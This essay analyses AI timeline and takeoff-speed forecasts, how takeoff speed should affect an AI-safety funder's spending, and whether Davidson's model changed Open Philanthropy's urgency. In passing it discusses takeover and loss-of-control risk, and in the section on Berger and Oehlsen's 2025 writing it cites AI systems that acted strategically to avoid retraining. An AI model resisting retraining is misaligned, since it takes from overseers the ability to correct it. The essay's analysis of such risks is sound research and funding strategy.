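This gives a date of about May 2028. The date isn't very sensitive to the current uplift. Estimates of that uplift ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in Anthropic's staff survey, but starting from 1.04 delays the date by less than two years. The doubling time matters more. Anthropic's surveys implied about 2 months, or 3.5 after a correction for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

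All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and the AI Futures Project admitted that these choices might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The August version also responded to an objection the reviewer had made to Davidson's model. It simulates the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

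### The 2043 median and later forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change came after METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up, which Lifland's group calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and others in April 2025. The group posted the November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

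Other measures had shown slower progress than that scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. A single estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 is weak evidence for moving a forecast by a year or more. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had also recently moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026.

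On 25 November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is an easier target than Davidson's, where AI must match professionals in every field. Legg has changed his mind less than most, as he was already predicting around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

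| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 (median) |
| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| GATE, Epoch's later model | AGI | 2034 (with median inputs) |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI makes human AI researchers obsolete | 2027 |
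| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | before 2028 (over 50%) |

These dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. AI that replaces AI researchers could arrive well before AI that can do everyone's job, though most of these forecasters expect the second to follow soon after. The academics' answers also depended heavily on wording. When the survey asked about the automation of all human jobs, their median answer was 2116.

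In 2023, Davidson's median was a little earlier than that of academics in the field. By late 2026, it was later than almost every forecast from people who build such models. Events haven't refuted his forecast, since a tenth of his runs reached full automation before 2030. His alternative set of runs, with a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, has held up better, since its median of 2033.7 is close to GATE's date.

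## Why would a short takeoff make a funder hurry?

Forecasts like these matter to a funder only if they change what is worth funding, or when. Davidson argued in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the speed of takeoff affects both.

Before AI becomes too powerful to control, people may get clear evidence of the danger, for example by catching AI systems seeking power that nobody meant them to have. In a faster takeoff, fewer people will be paying attention when that evidence appears, and they will have less time to respond. Davidson expected safety research to be especially valuable when done on AI that closely resembles later dangerous systems but isn't yet dangerous, and a faster takeoff also leaves less time for that research. More money can't bring it forward much, because nobody can study such systems before they exist.

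A short takeoff also gives progress less time to spread, so fewer companies and countries have advanced AI. One of them is then more likely to gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination.

In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has time to change the world first, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Davidson thought this might favour building general influence over making specific plans. By the same reasoning, specific plans are more likely to be useful to a funder who expects a fast takeoff, since less will change between its start and end.

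People can get less done during a short takeoff, so more depends on what they have finished beforehand.

### A grant that takes three and a half years

In a hypothetical example, a funder starts work on a grant for a new safety research team on the day AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The funder takes six months to decide, the team takes a year to hire its staff, and the research takes two years to produce results. The takeoff lengths below are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of Davidson's runs.

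| Length of takeoff | State of the grant when takeoff ends | Latest start for results by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | The team has been hiring for about four months | 2.7 years before takeoff |
| 2.9 years | Research has run for 1.4 of its 2 years | 0.6 years before takeoff |
| 12.5 years | Results have been available for 9 years | 9 years into takeoff |

Results that arrive on the last day are of little use, because developers need time to apply them. If they need a year, the latest start moves a year earlier in every row, to 1.6 years before takeoff in the median case. A funder who waits for takeoff to begin will probably also notice it late, because nobody can measure the 20% directly.

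The funder can save time by giving the money to an existing team, but only if somebody has already paid to build one. Without the year of hiring, the grant takes 2.5 years and just fits into the median takeoff. AI might also speed up the research itself.

### What to pay for beforehand

Many useful projects take longer than the grant in this example. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) lists founding a research field, building an organisation or movement, training students, and rising through the ranks of a government. When the researcher Allan Dafoe described "AI governance" to Ord about ten years earlier, Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A funder who wants such a field to exist during a three-year takeoff has to start paying for it years in advance.

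Research on nearly finished systems has to wait, but a funder can prepare for it by keeping money in reserve and supporting the people who will do it. An essay from the Global Priorities Project made a similar distinction between kinds of work on existential risk and favoured putting more early effort into choosing a direction, improving skills and growing the field.

Calculations about takeoff itself also suggest starting safety research early. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month takeoff, using the AI Futures Project's estimate of the time from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, the final system's monthly risk of causing a permanent loss of human control is about 57 times a proposed limit of roughly 1%. Safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times to meet the limit, and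 each halving takes about three months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety and none into building better AI. That adds up to about 17 months, almost the whole takeoff. Each halving achieved before takeoff would save about three months.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The company generally does best by doing more of this research early in takeoff, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. In the main scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Both papers rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. They also assume that what researchers learn from weaker AI helps with stronger AI. If little of it does, that weakens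 the case for early research and supports Davidson's case for studying nearly finished systems.

### The date as well as the speed

A takeoff lasting 0.8 years that begins in January 2040 ends that October. The funder in the example could start as late as spring 2037 and still have results by the time it ends. A takeoff lasting 12.5 years that begins in December 2026 ends in mid-2039, before the short one has started. A funder therefore can't tell how much time is left from the speed of takeoff alone. In Davidson's model, a faster takeoff comes with a later AGI date if the training requirement stays the same.

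A funder would spend differently for each of the two dates. If a short takeoff comes in 2040, the funder has time to support students, new fields and politicians at the start of their careers, and can invest some of the money in the meantime. Much of the technical research done now might be out of date by then. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050.

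If a short takeoff is starting now, the hypothetical grant will come too late even if the funder approves it faster. Money can still help people already doing the work, including those making detailed plans that use existing safety techniques.

Nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so a funder has to weigh many possible dates. Ord estimates a one-in-five chance that it will happen within five years, with a median date of 2038. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. That figure treats work as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, but many people argue that work is worth more if AI comes soon. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

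### Are the early cases easier to influence?

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, people should favour work on risks that might come early. If AI comes late, more people will probably have joined the work by then, and each extra person adds less than the one before. If it comes soon, the few people already working on its risks will do most of the work that gets done. An early arrival can therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone would suggest.

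*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, quantifies this argument. It starts with Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects, then multiplies the estimate for each period by how much influence a person working now might have over that period.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Influence multiplier | Share after weighting |
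|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies these shares to a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes a person 40% more effective from graduation until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree scores slightly higher than going straight to work, at 63 (1.4 × 45) compared with 60. With them, it scores lower, at about 60 compared with 87, because the student misses the two most valuable years. The same calculation applies to a funder deciding whether to pay for the degree.

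The multipliers are weak evidence. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and even according to the post, they may be completely wrong. The degree would be the worse choice with any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029, but that threshold depends on the assumed 40% gain.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the argument, especially for funders. It compares cases in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover, it points out, depends on how good the future would otherwise be:

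benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

With more time, institutions might better handle other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. By 2045, however, authoritarian countries might have more control over the technology. One person estimated that the future would be 29% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and another estimated 54%. By those estimates, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

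Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that standard. It is less convinced that funders would, because skilled people are scarcer than money in the 2027 case. Tens of billions of dollars can't do much good before there are projects to spend them on. With more time, funders can increase their grants gradually. A slower takeoff might also let them hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers without the usual recruiting delays. Forethought therefore suggests that funders trying to prevent a takeover focus on dates closer to 2035. It tentatively favours dates such as 2045 for work on making the future better if no takeover happens.

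The estimates of the future's value can't support much, because Forethought says that making them on a different day could easily have ranked the 2027 case first. The point about money is stronger. As the invented grant illustrates, money can't influence a takeoff that ends before anyone can use it. That is an objection to large new programmes, but not to quickly giving more to teams that can already use it. Forethought also leaves aside how likely each date is. A funder who thinks 2027 much more likely than 2035 could accept the whole argument and still spend mainly on the 2027 case.

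### How much to spend each year

Money that a funder saves can grow, but it may be useless if AGI arrives before the funder spends it. Cook and Corlouer built a mathematical model to find the best balance. They imagined a single funder controlling all the money set aside by like-minded donors for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over how AI is developed, and invests the rest. The best plan is the one that maximises

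∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. The last factor discounts future success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless.

The table shows the best average spending from 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital per year.

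| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Donors were spending at most 3% a year at the time, which was below the best rate in every case. At medium difficulty, moving the median date from 2040 to 2030 raises the best rate from 12% to 30%.

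A harder problem raises the best spending rate if AGI is near but lowers it if AGI is far off. This is partly because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. If AGI is decades away, a funder facing a hard problem can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but with only a few years left, saving doesn't have time to pay off.

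Takeoff speed enters the model only indirectly, through a "fire alarm", a short advance warning of when AGI will arrive. If the funder gets six months' warning and can spend 10% of its money in that time, the outcome is 36% better by the model's measure than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it is 56% better. A short takeoff is like a short warning, in that it makes money held in reserve less useful. Surprisingly, the best rate of spending before the alarm was also higher than it was with no alarm.

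The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook had spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. It also mostly leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought the 2% discount was far too high. A lower discount would lower the best spending rate, since the funder would lose less by waiting.

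The $4 billion figure was also shaky. Cook and Corlouer based it on donors' total wealth of about $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, a funder with much less money saves more at first.

An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also gives value to money left over after AGI, and still finds that donors should spend faster if AGI is near. But its donors choose their spending only once a decade, so it can't show how they should respond to a three-year takeoff.

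In Cook and Corlouer's results, the loss from spending at the wrong rate also depends on when AGI is expected. At medium difficulty, the best plan did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year when the median AGI date was 2030, but only 12% better when it was 2050.

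## Did the model change how urgent Open Philanthropy thought AI risk was?

A funder that expects a short takeoff has reasons to spend earlier and decide faster, and Open Philanthropy eventually did both. By 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in one year, about six times its 2024 total. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. But the increase in spending and speed came three years after Davidson's report, and the post explains it without mentioning his model.

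That leaves three explanations. The model may have changed what people at the funder believed, perhaps slowly. It may have put numbers on what they believed already. Or AI systems may have changed their minds, beginning with ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Each would have left different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The model changed beliefs | Staff bring their dates forward or speed up grants in 2022 or 2023, and some of them credit the model |
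| The model expressed existing beliefs | Staff were already planning for AI within a few years before December 2021, when Davidson had a working spreadsheet |
| AI progress changed beliefs | The least worried people change the most, after new AI systems come out, and point to those systems |

More than one can be true, because people at the funder started from very different views.

### At least 10% by 2036

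In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area without this belief, but that the belief was important for ranking it as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. His case for acting soon therefore depended much more on the chance that AI would come early than on the most likely date. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* in 2025 that the estimate had "felt very bold at the time".

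Karnofsky later named one post as the best public record of his views in November 2021 and for several years before that. It gives these probabilities for transformative AI, along with the range of other people's answers that he could sympathise with:

| Arrival by | Karnofsky's estimate | Answers he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
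| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Davidson's spreadsheet was working a month later, so these figures are a fairly good record of what the head of the funder's AI work thought before the model could have influenced him.

A tenth of Davidson's runs reached full automation before 2030 and half reached it by 2043, which puts the chance by 2036 between 10% and 50%. Karnofsky already considered that whole range reasonable. But the model's median came 17 years before his, and for a harder target. Someone who shared his 2021 views therefore had good reason to move their median earlier after reading Davidson, but they already held the belief that Karnofsky had used since 2016 to justify making AI a priority.

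### Yudkowsky's charge

A public dispute arose in December 2025 over whether the funder had acted on that belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had received money from Open Philanthropy, and has argued for decades that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that the funder had believed AGI was about 30 years away and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was under 10%. He said these beliefs had controlled its grants and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that the views of Cotra and Carlsmith were representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based roughly on them.

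He asked for evidence to the contrary, but it had to show that, before ChatGPT, someone with shorter timelines had real power over substantial funding or the organisation had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that some employees had disagreed, or that the funder had tolerated their disagreement, was not enough. He explained the cut-off in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* also appeared. He thought the funder's opinions had followed the approval of people it cared about, and that ChatGPT had changed which opinions won approval. He therefore didn't think its later beliefs could show how it had reasoned before.

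Karnofsky had left the funder by then, but he answered as the person who had overseen its AI work from 2016 to 2022. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and was also a big bet on early AI compared with what most people assumed. He said he had spent significant time asking what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and checking that it was doing the most important of those things.

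He also disputed the idea that a bad forecast means bad decisions. A trader has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk, but doesn't need a careful probability for every future price. Karnofsky thought that doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have made things worse. Many had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some had treated the amount of money given out as a measure of success. He wouldn't have wanted more of that attitude even if AGI had been a year away.

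He made concessions about the forecast itself. He now put the chance of AGI by about 2031 at over 50%, and thought his old estimates could plausibly count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. He acknowledged that Kokotajlo had been more correct in an earlier exchange. He didn't say what had changed his mind or mention Davidson's model in his reply.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a grantee of the funder, appears to have written the most direct answer to the charge about money (another commenter calls it "Buck's take"). By this account, many staff thought a future with early AI and high risk was easier to influence, so they favoured grants aimed at it regardless of which future they thought most likely. Shlegeris's sense was that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at AI arriving in under 30 years and a risk above 10%. A funder that had done whatever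 was best for late, fairly safe AI would have made very different grants. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence and acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He compared the 10% estimate to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, announcing that the ship might take on enough water to sink within a week while someone else tried to get passengers into the lifeboats. But this is an objection to how worried the funder sounded and what it told other people. It doesn't show that the funder planned only for late AI. The 2016 post is good evidence that it didn't, because it was written long before anyone had a reputation to defend in this argument.

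### What people said in private

Some other recollections suggest that the funder and the people around it were more worried than the public record shows. One commenter described a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts took short timelines seriously but didn't want this known, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into but not that it was dangerous.

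Another commenter, apparently Toby Ord, had asked eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to draw their probability curves for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The institute was separate from the funder, but Yudkowsky's charge had also covered Oxford. A different commenter, who had also looked into timelines in 2017, recalled that close advisers to the funder's staff expected AI in 10 to 20 years. This commenter had the impression that people around the funder generally expected it sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

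Even Bio Anchors was bold by outside standards. One participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that it had predicted billion-dollar training runs in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost $300 million.

People shared these memories years later, and some of the memories are about unnamed advisers. Several of these people had received the funder's money or had reason to defend its record. But their accounts agree with each other and with what the funder published in 2016. They fit the second explanation much better than the first, because they describe people who already thought in 2017, six years before Davidson's simulation, that AGI might come by 2034.

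### "Bigger updates"

Only one comment in the thread credits the takeoff report with changing anyone's mind. The commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, had worked at CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that Open Philanthropy funded. He wrote that the work "caused bigger updates", but in context those words are much weaker evidence that the model changed the funder's judgment than they seem when quoted alone.

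He had been listing research that might have supported Bio Anchors better. For example, someone could have tested whether the gap between natural and human designs stays about the same across technologies, or whether it was the same in 1950 as it is today. He expected readers to ask why Open Philanthropy hadn't done this. He answered that he didn't know what it had been thinking, but that few people could do such work and many of them had better things to do. He gave the takeoff report as an example of something better, and thought it had changed views more than the missing research would have.

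So he was comparing the report with research that nobody did. He didn't say whose beliefs had changed, and may have meant his own or those of AI safety researchers in general. He thought Bio Anchors had forecast transformative AI too late, mainly because it ignored how earlier AI would speed up progress, and he credited Davidson with pointing this out. He had some inside knowledge of the funder's views around 2020, and agreed with Yudkowsky that they amounted to a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he hadn't seen the takeoff report being made.

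He also doubted that such beliefs affected technical research grants much. Like Shlegeris, he thought people nearly always prefer to act on the possibility of early AI because they have more influence over it. If that is right, the model could have moved everybody's median by a decade and left most technical grants unchanged. He recalled that while he was at CHAI, he asked someone from the funder what they believed on some question. The person refused to say, because they didn't want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's.

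### The year before ChatGPT

The engineer who dated Davidson's spreadsheet to December 2021 was replying to the same commenter. The date bears on a suspicion the commenter had raised and rejected, that the funder held back a report about short timelines until ChatGPT made the subject respectable. Only two months passed between ChatGPT's release and the public draft, and he didn't believe that a large, timid organisation could notice the change of mood, revise its strategy, tell its staff, remember the report, polish it and get it past the communications team in that time.

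The engineer's account partly undercuts this argument, because a report that was basically final before ChatGPT didn't need two months of polishing. But the delay can be explained by ordinary causes, without suppression. Davidson was still revising the report in 2022, and the funder's worldview investigations usually took more than a year, with a long round of expert review at the end.

The same chronology also provides the best case for the first explanation. For most of 2022, colleagues could learn from the model but ChatGPT didn't yet exist, so it can't explain any change of mind in those months. There were some signs of such a change. That August, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The same year, Karnofsky published an essay on how to align transformative AI if a company thinks it can build it within a year, which Open Philanthropy includes among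 its key staff writings. Both gave Davidson feedback on his report.

The model may have contributed to either Karnofsky's essay or Cotra's shift to an earlier date. The case is weaker for Karnofsky's essay, because he says he had been asking since 2016 what to do with three years left. It is stronger for Cotra's shift, because Davidson added AI's help with research to her framework, and that help is a reason to expect an earlier date. But she could have known of this argument without being moved by it, and GPT-3 and its successors had also been improving since she wrote Bio Anchors.

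The best-documented change of mind is Davidson's own. He wrote in his report that the framework had made him think AGI by 2060 was more likely than he had thought before. He worked at Open Philanthropy, but as a researcher, and he didn't run a grant programme.

Karnofsky went on leave on 8 March 2023, six weeks after the draft appeared, to work directly on AI safety. His departure is weak evidence of haste, because Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, wrote that the leadership had been discussing since 2018 how the organisation would run without him and had been preparing for this particular step for more than a year. It probably reduced the model's influence overall, because the senior person who had followed its argument most closely stopped running the organisation just as the report came out.

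### What the letters give as reasons

Alexander Berger became sole chief executive that summer. He had spent most of his career there on global health and US policy. Smith (2026) writes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Berger was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI risk when he arrived. His annual letters are the fullest public account of why the funder changed its spending.

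Open Philanthropy's first letter after the draft, published in May 2023, gives Davidson's model one line in a list of staff publications. The letter also announces a review of how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks, but the funder had decided to do that review in autumn 2022. Berger's reasons were that the funder's assets had lost almost half their value and that work on catastrophic risks could now use more money.

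A year later, Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported the result. The funder aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find good enough grants. Two of the three main reasons had nothing to do with AI timelines. One was the fall in assets, which affected global health more because many of its grants were only just worth making. The other was the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to the same causes. Berger estimated that this had cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. The funder assumes by default that returns are logarithmic:

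value of one more dollar ∝ 1 ÷ total spending on the problem

If total spending falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good. FTX's collapse could therefore more than double the good done by an extra dollar given to AI safety, even if no one changed their mind about when AI would arrive.

The third reason was the public attention that AI had attracted since ChatGPT. Governments were now willing to act, which made the problem more tractable. Berger wrote that some colleagues had "already assumed a high probability" of such breakthroughs and were less surprised, but that the rapid advances had led him to expect AI to be more transformative. This roughly fits the second and third explanations combined, since the AI specialists had held their views for years and Berger, the chief executive, was catching up because of what AI could do.

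He expected AI to have a vast effect on society "over the next few decades", and did not yet talk as if only a few years were left. The funder had also raised its standard for catastrophic-risk grants after FTX collapsed, and kept it there after the review. A funder that believed takeoff was close would have had reason to consider lowering the standard.

The tone had changed by March 2025, when Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that timelines had "seemingly shortened". He called it a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, to spend significantly faster. He thought the funder had been too slow to expand its technical safety grants in 2024 and was now trying to catch up. It had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants. It had also not recognized quickly enough that better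 AI was making safety research more useful.

That admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that Davidson's report spurred Open Philanthropy into action in 2023. Cotra, who knew the model well, had managed those grants. In 2024 she switched to tracking AI's abilities and planning for transformative AI within a few years. The model might lead someone to do that kind of work, but Berger doesn't say why she switched.

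Berger and Oehlsen came closest to citing the model later in 2025, when they wrote that AI might soon automate software engineering, and that "early modeling suggests this could lead to a powerful feedback loop". That loop is the main mechanism in Davidson's model, but several other groups had also modelled it by then, and Berger and Oehlsen don't name any of the modellers. The loop is one item in a long list that also includes AI's performance on benchmarks, more than $200 billion of spending on data centres in 2024, a Metaculus median of June 2033 for AGI, and AI systems that had acted strategically to avoid retraining. Berger and Oehlsen mention frameworks for forecasting timelines and takeoff speeds among the work they value, but they don't say that any such framework changed a grant.

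In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was, especially in the previous couple of months. He pointed to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and AI doing large pieces of engineering work. He had begun each of the last few years thinking that rapid progress wouldn't necessarily slow down, while "on some level expecting that it probably would".

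Davidson had forecast the opposite, that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research. Whatever Berger thought of that argument in 2023, by his own description new AI systems, not the argument, overturned his expectation of a slowdown year after year.

Emily Oehlsen took over the AI work in March 2025 and evidently wrote the 2026 post on scaling it up. She attributed her shorter timelines mainly to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth, and her daily use of AI. She added that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner. Davidson, who had left the organisation by then, could be among them.

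### When the money came

Open Philanthropy's grants rose most before 2023 and after 2024. If Davidson's model had made the funder hurry, the larger increases might have come in 2023 or 2024. Berger reported that grants for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. In early 2023 the funder lifted a pause on new commitments in that portfolio, and that year it expanded its staff more than its grants, which hadn't "increased much yet".

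The funder has published comparable AI totals for more recent years:

| Year | Technical AI safety research | All AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | no total yet | on track for over $1 billion |

The commitments for August 2026 came to $352 million, slightly more than for the whole of 2025. In 2026 the funder also made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

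Grant totals are a poor measure of urgency, because a funder can be very worried and still find little to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants, wrote in 2020 that nobody knew whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of talented people and strategic clarity limited what it could do in the early years. Low spending before 2022 therefore doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, and spending is high in 2026 partly because the field had grown large enough to use the money.

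The funder's biosecurity grants grew about fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, while its AI safety grants grew about sixfold. The funder was also expanding its work on global health and farm animals. Some of the growth in AI grants must come from factors that apply to all these areas, such as faster approvals, more staff, and donors who wanted to give more. Oehlsen also wanted organisations to grow in time for new money that might soon arrive from other philanthropists. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, because fear of AI-designed pathogens is itself a reason to spend more on it.

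How the funder worked is better evidence of urgency than how much it gave. It reduced the usual approval for a grant to one person besides the lead investigator. In 2025, Claire Zabel set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams continued to plan for a range of dates. This is close to what a reader of Davidson's report might have recommended in 2023, but it came two years later, when coding agents were also giving people who had never read the report reason to expect transformative AI soon.

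### Different people, different reasons

The second explanation best fits the people who ran the AI grants before 2023. In 2016 Karnofsky had already estimated the probability that AI would come early. In 2026 Oehlsen credited Muehlhauser, Zabel and a biosecurity colleague with focusing on these problems well before the rest of the world did. Davidson's model gave such people a useful, detailed argument that the final stretch of AI development would be fast, but most of them were already acting as though AI might come early.

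Progress in AI better explains the sense of urgency among the people who led the funder from 2023, and it is the explanation they themselves give. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have been only the beginning. Berger wrote in 2024 that the public interest had surprised the organisation but the underlying technology had not. The largest increases in spending and the plainest talk of having only a few years left came in 2025 and 2026, and the systems that Berger and Oehlsen named were the recent ones.

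The model's absence from these documents is evidence against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out. Annual letters are for donors, grantees and job applicants, and a chief executive has little reason to explain a simulation to them when he can show a chart of what AI can do. The people most likely to have learned from Davidson, such as Karnofsky, Cotra and Zabel, didn't write the letters. Internal discussions in 2022 may have differed from what the funder published. Tuna and Moskovitz also had the final say over most of the money, and there is no public evidence of whether either of them read the report.

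A forecast like Davidson's might also change minds without changing many grants because such work is hard to turn into a funding plan. In his March 2026 letter, Berger announced that Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith had all left during 2025. He was sorry to lose them, and wrote that he felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture work into a strategy for making grants. As an example, he wrote that the gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for AI safety and a funding plan "is large".

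## Did the critics change the funder's judgment?

Davidson asked for criticism before he published, including from people likely to disagree with him. He thanks 27 readers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who expected AI to advance more suddenly and be more dangerous than he did, and economists such as Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec. Other readers worked at Open Philanthropy, so objections could reach the funder through its own staff. Critics could also post their objections publicly or, in 2023, enter an essay contest the funder held to test its views on AI.

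### Comments on the draft

Davidson doesn't say in his acknowledgements which comments led to which changes. In the one clear case, he doubled his estimate of the chance of a large, sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 3% to 6%, after hearing Soares's argument about humans and chimpanzees. This affected his own adjusted forecast but not the simulation.

Kokotajlo, another of the 27, preferred a training requirement about three million times lower than Davidson's. Davidson kept his own figure for the main results but added the runs with a median of 10³¹ FLOP, which was still about 30 times Kokotajlo's figure. He doesn't say who prompted those runs. The reviewer whose questions are public thought the effective FLOP gap was probably wider than 4 orders of magnitude, but Davidson's best guess in the final report is 4.

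Davidson's overall forecast hardly changed between the January draft and the June summary. In January he gave chances of a takeoff in under one year and in under three years that almost match those implied by his June percentiles. Any large effect reviewers had on the forecast came before the draft was public.

Yudkowsky had less faith in this kind of exchange. He had published a long attack on Bio Anchors, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he wrote that it had "roughly zero impact" on the funder. He had expected this, so he hadn't put more effort into persuading the funder. A commenter pointed out that Cotra brought her forecast forward only two years after her report, which seemed quick for an organisation Yudkowsky considered irredeemably broken. But Cotra's revision doesn't show that Yudkowsky's essay influenced her.

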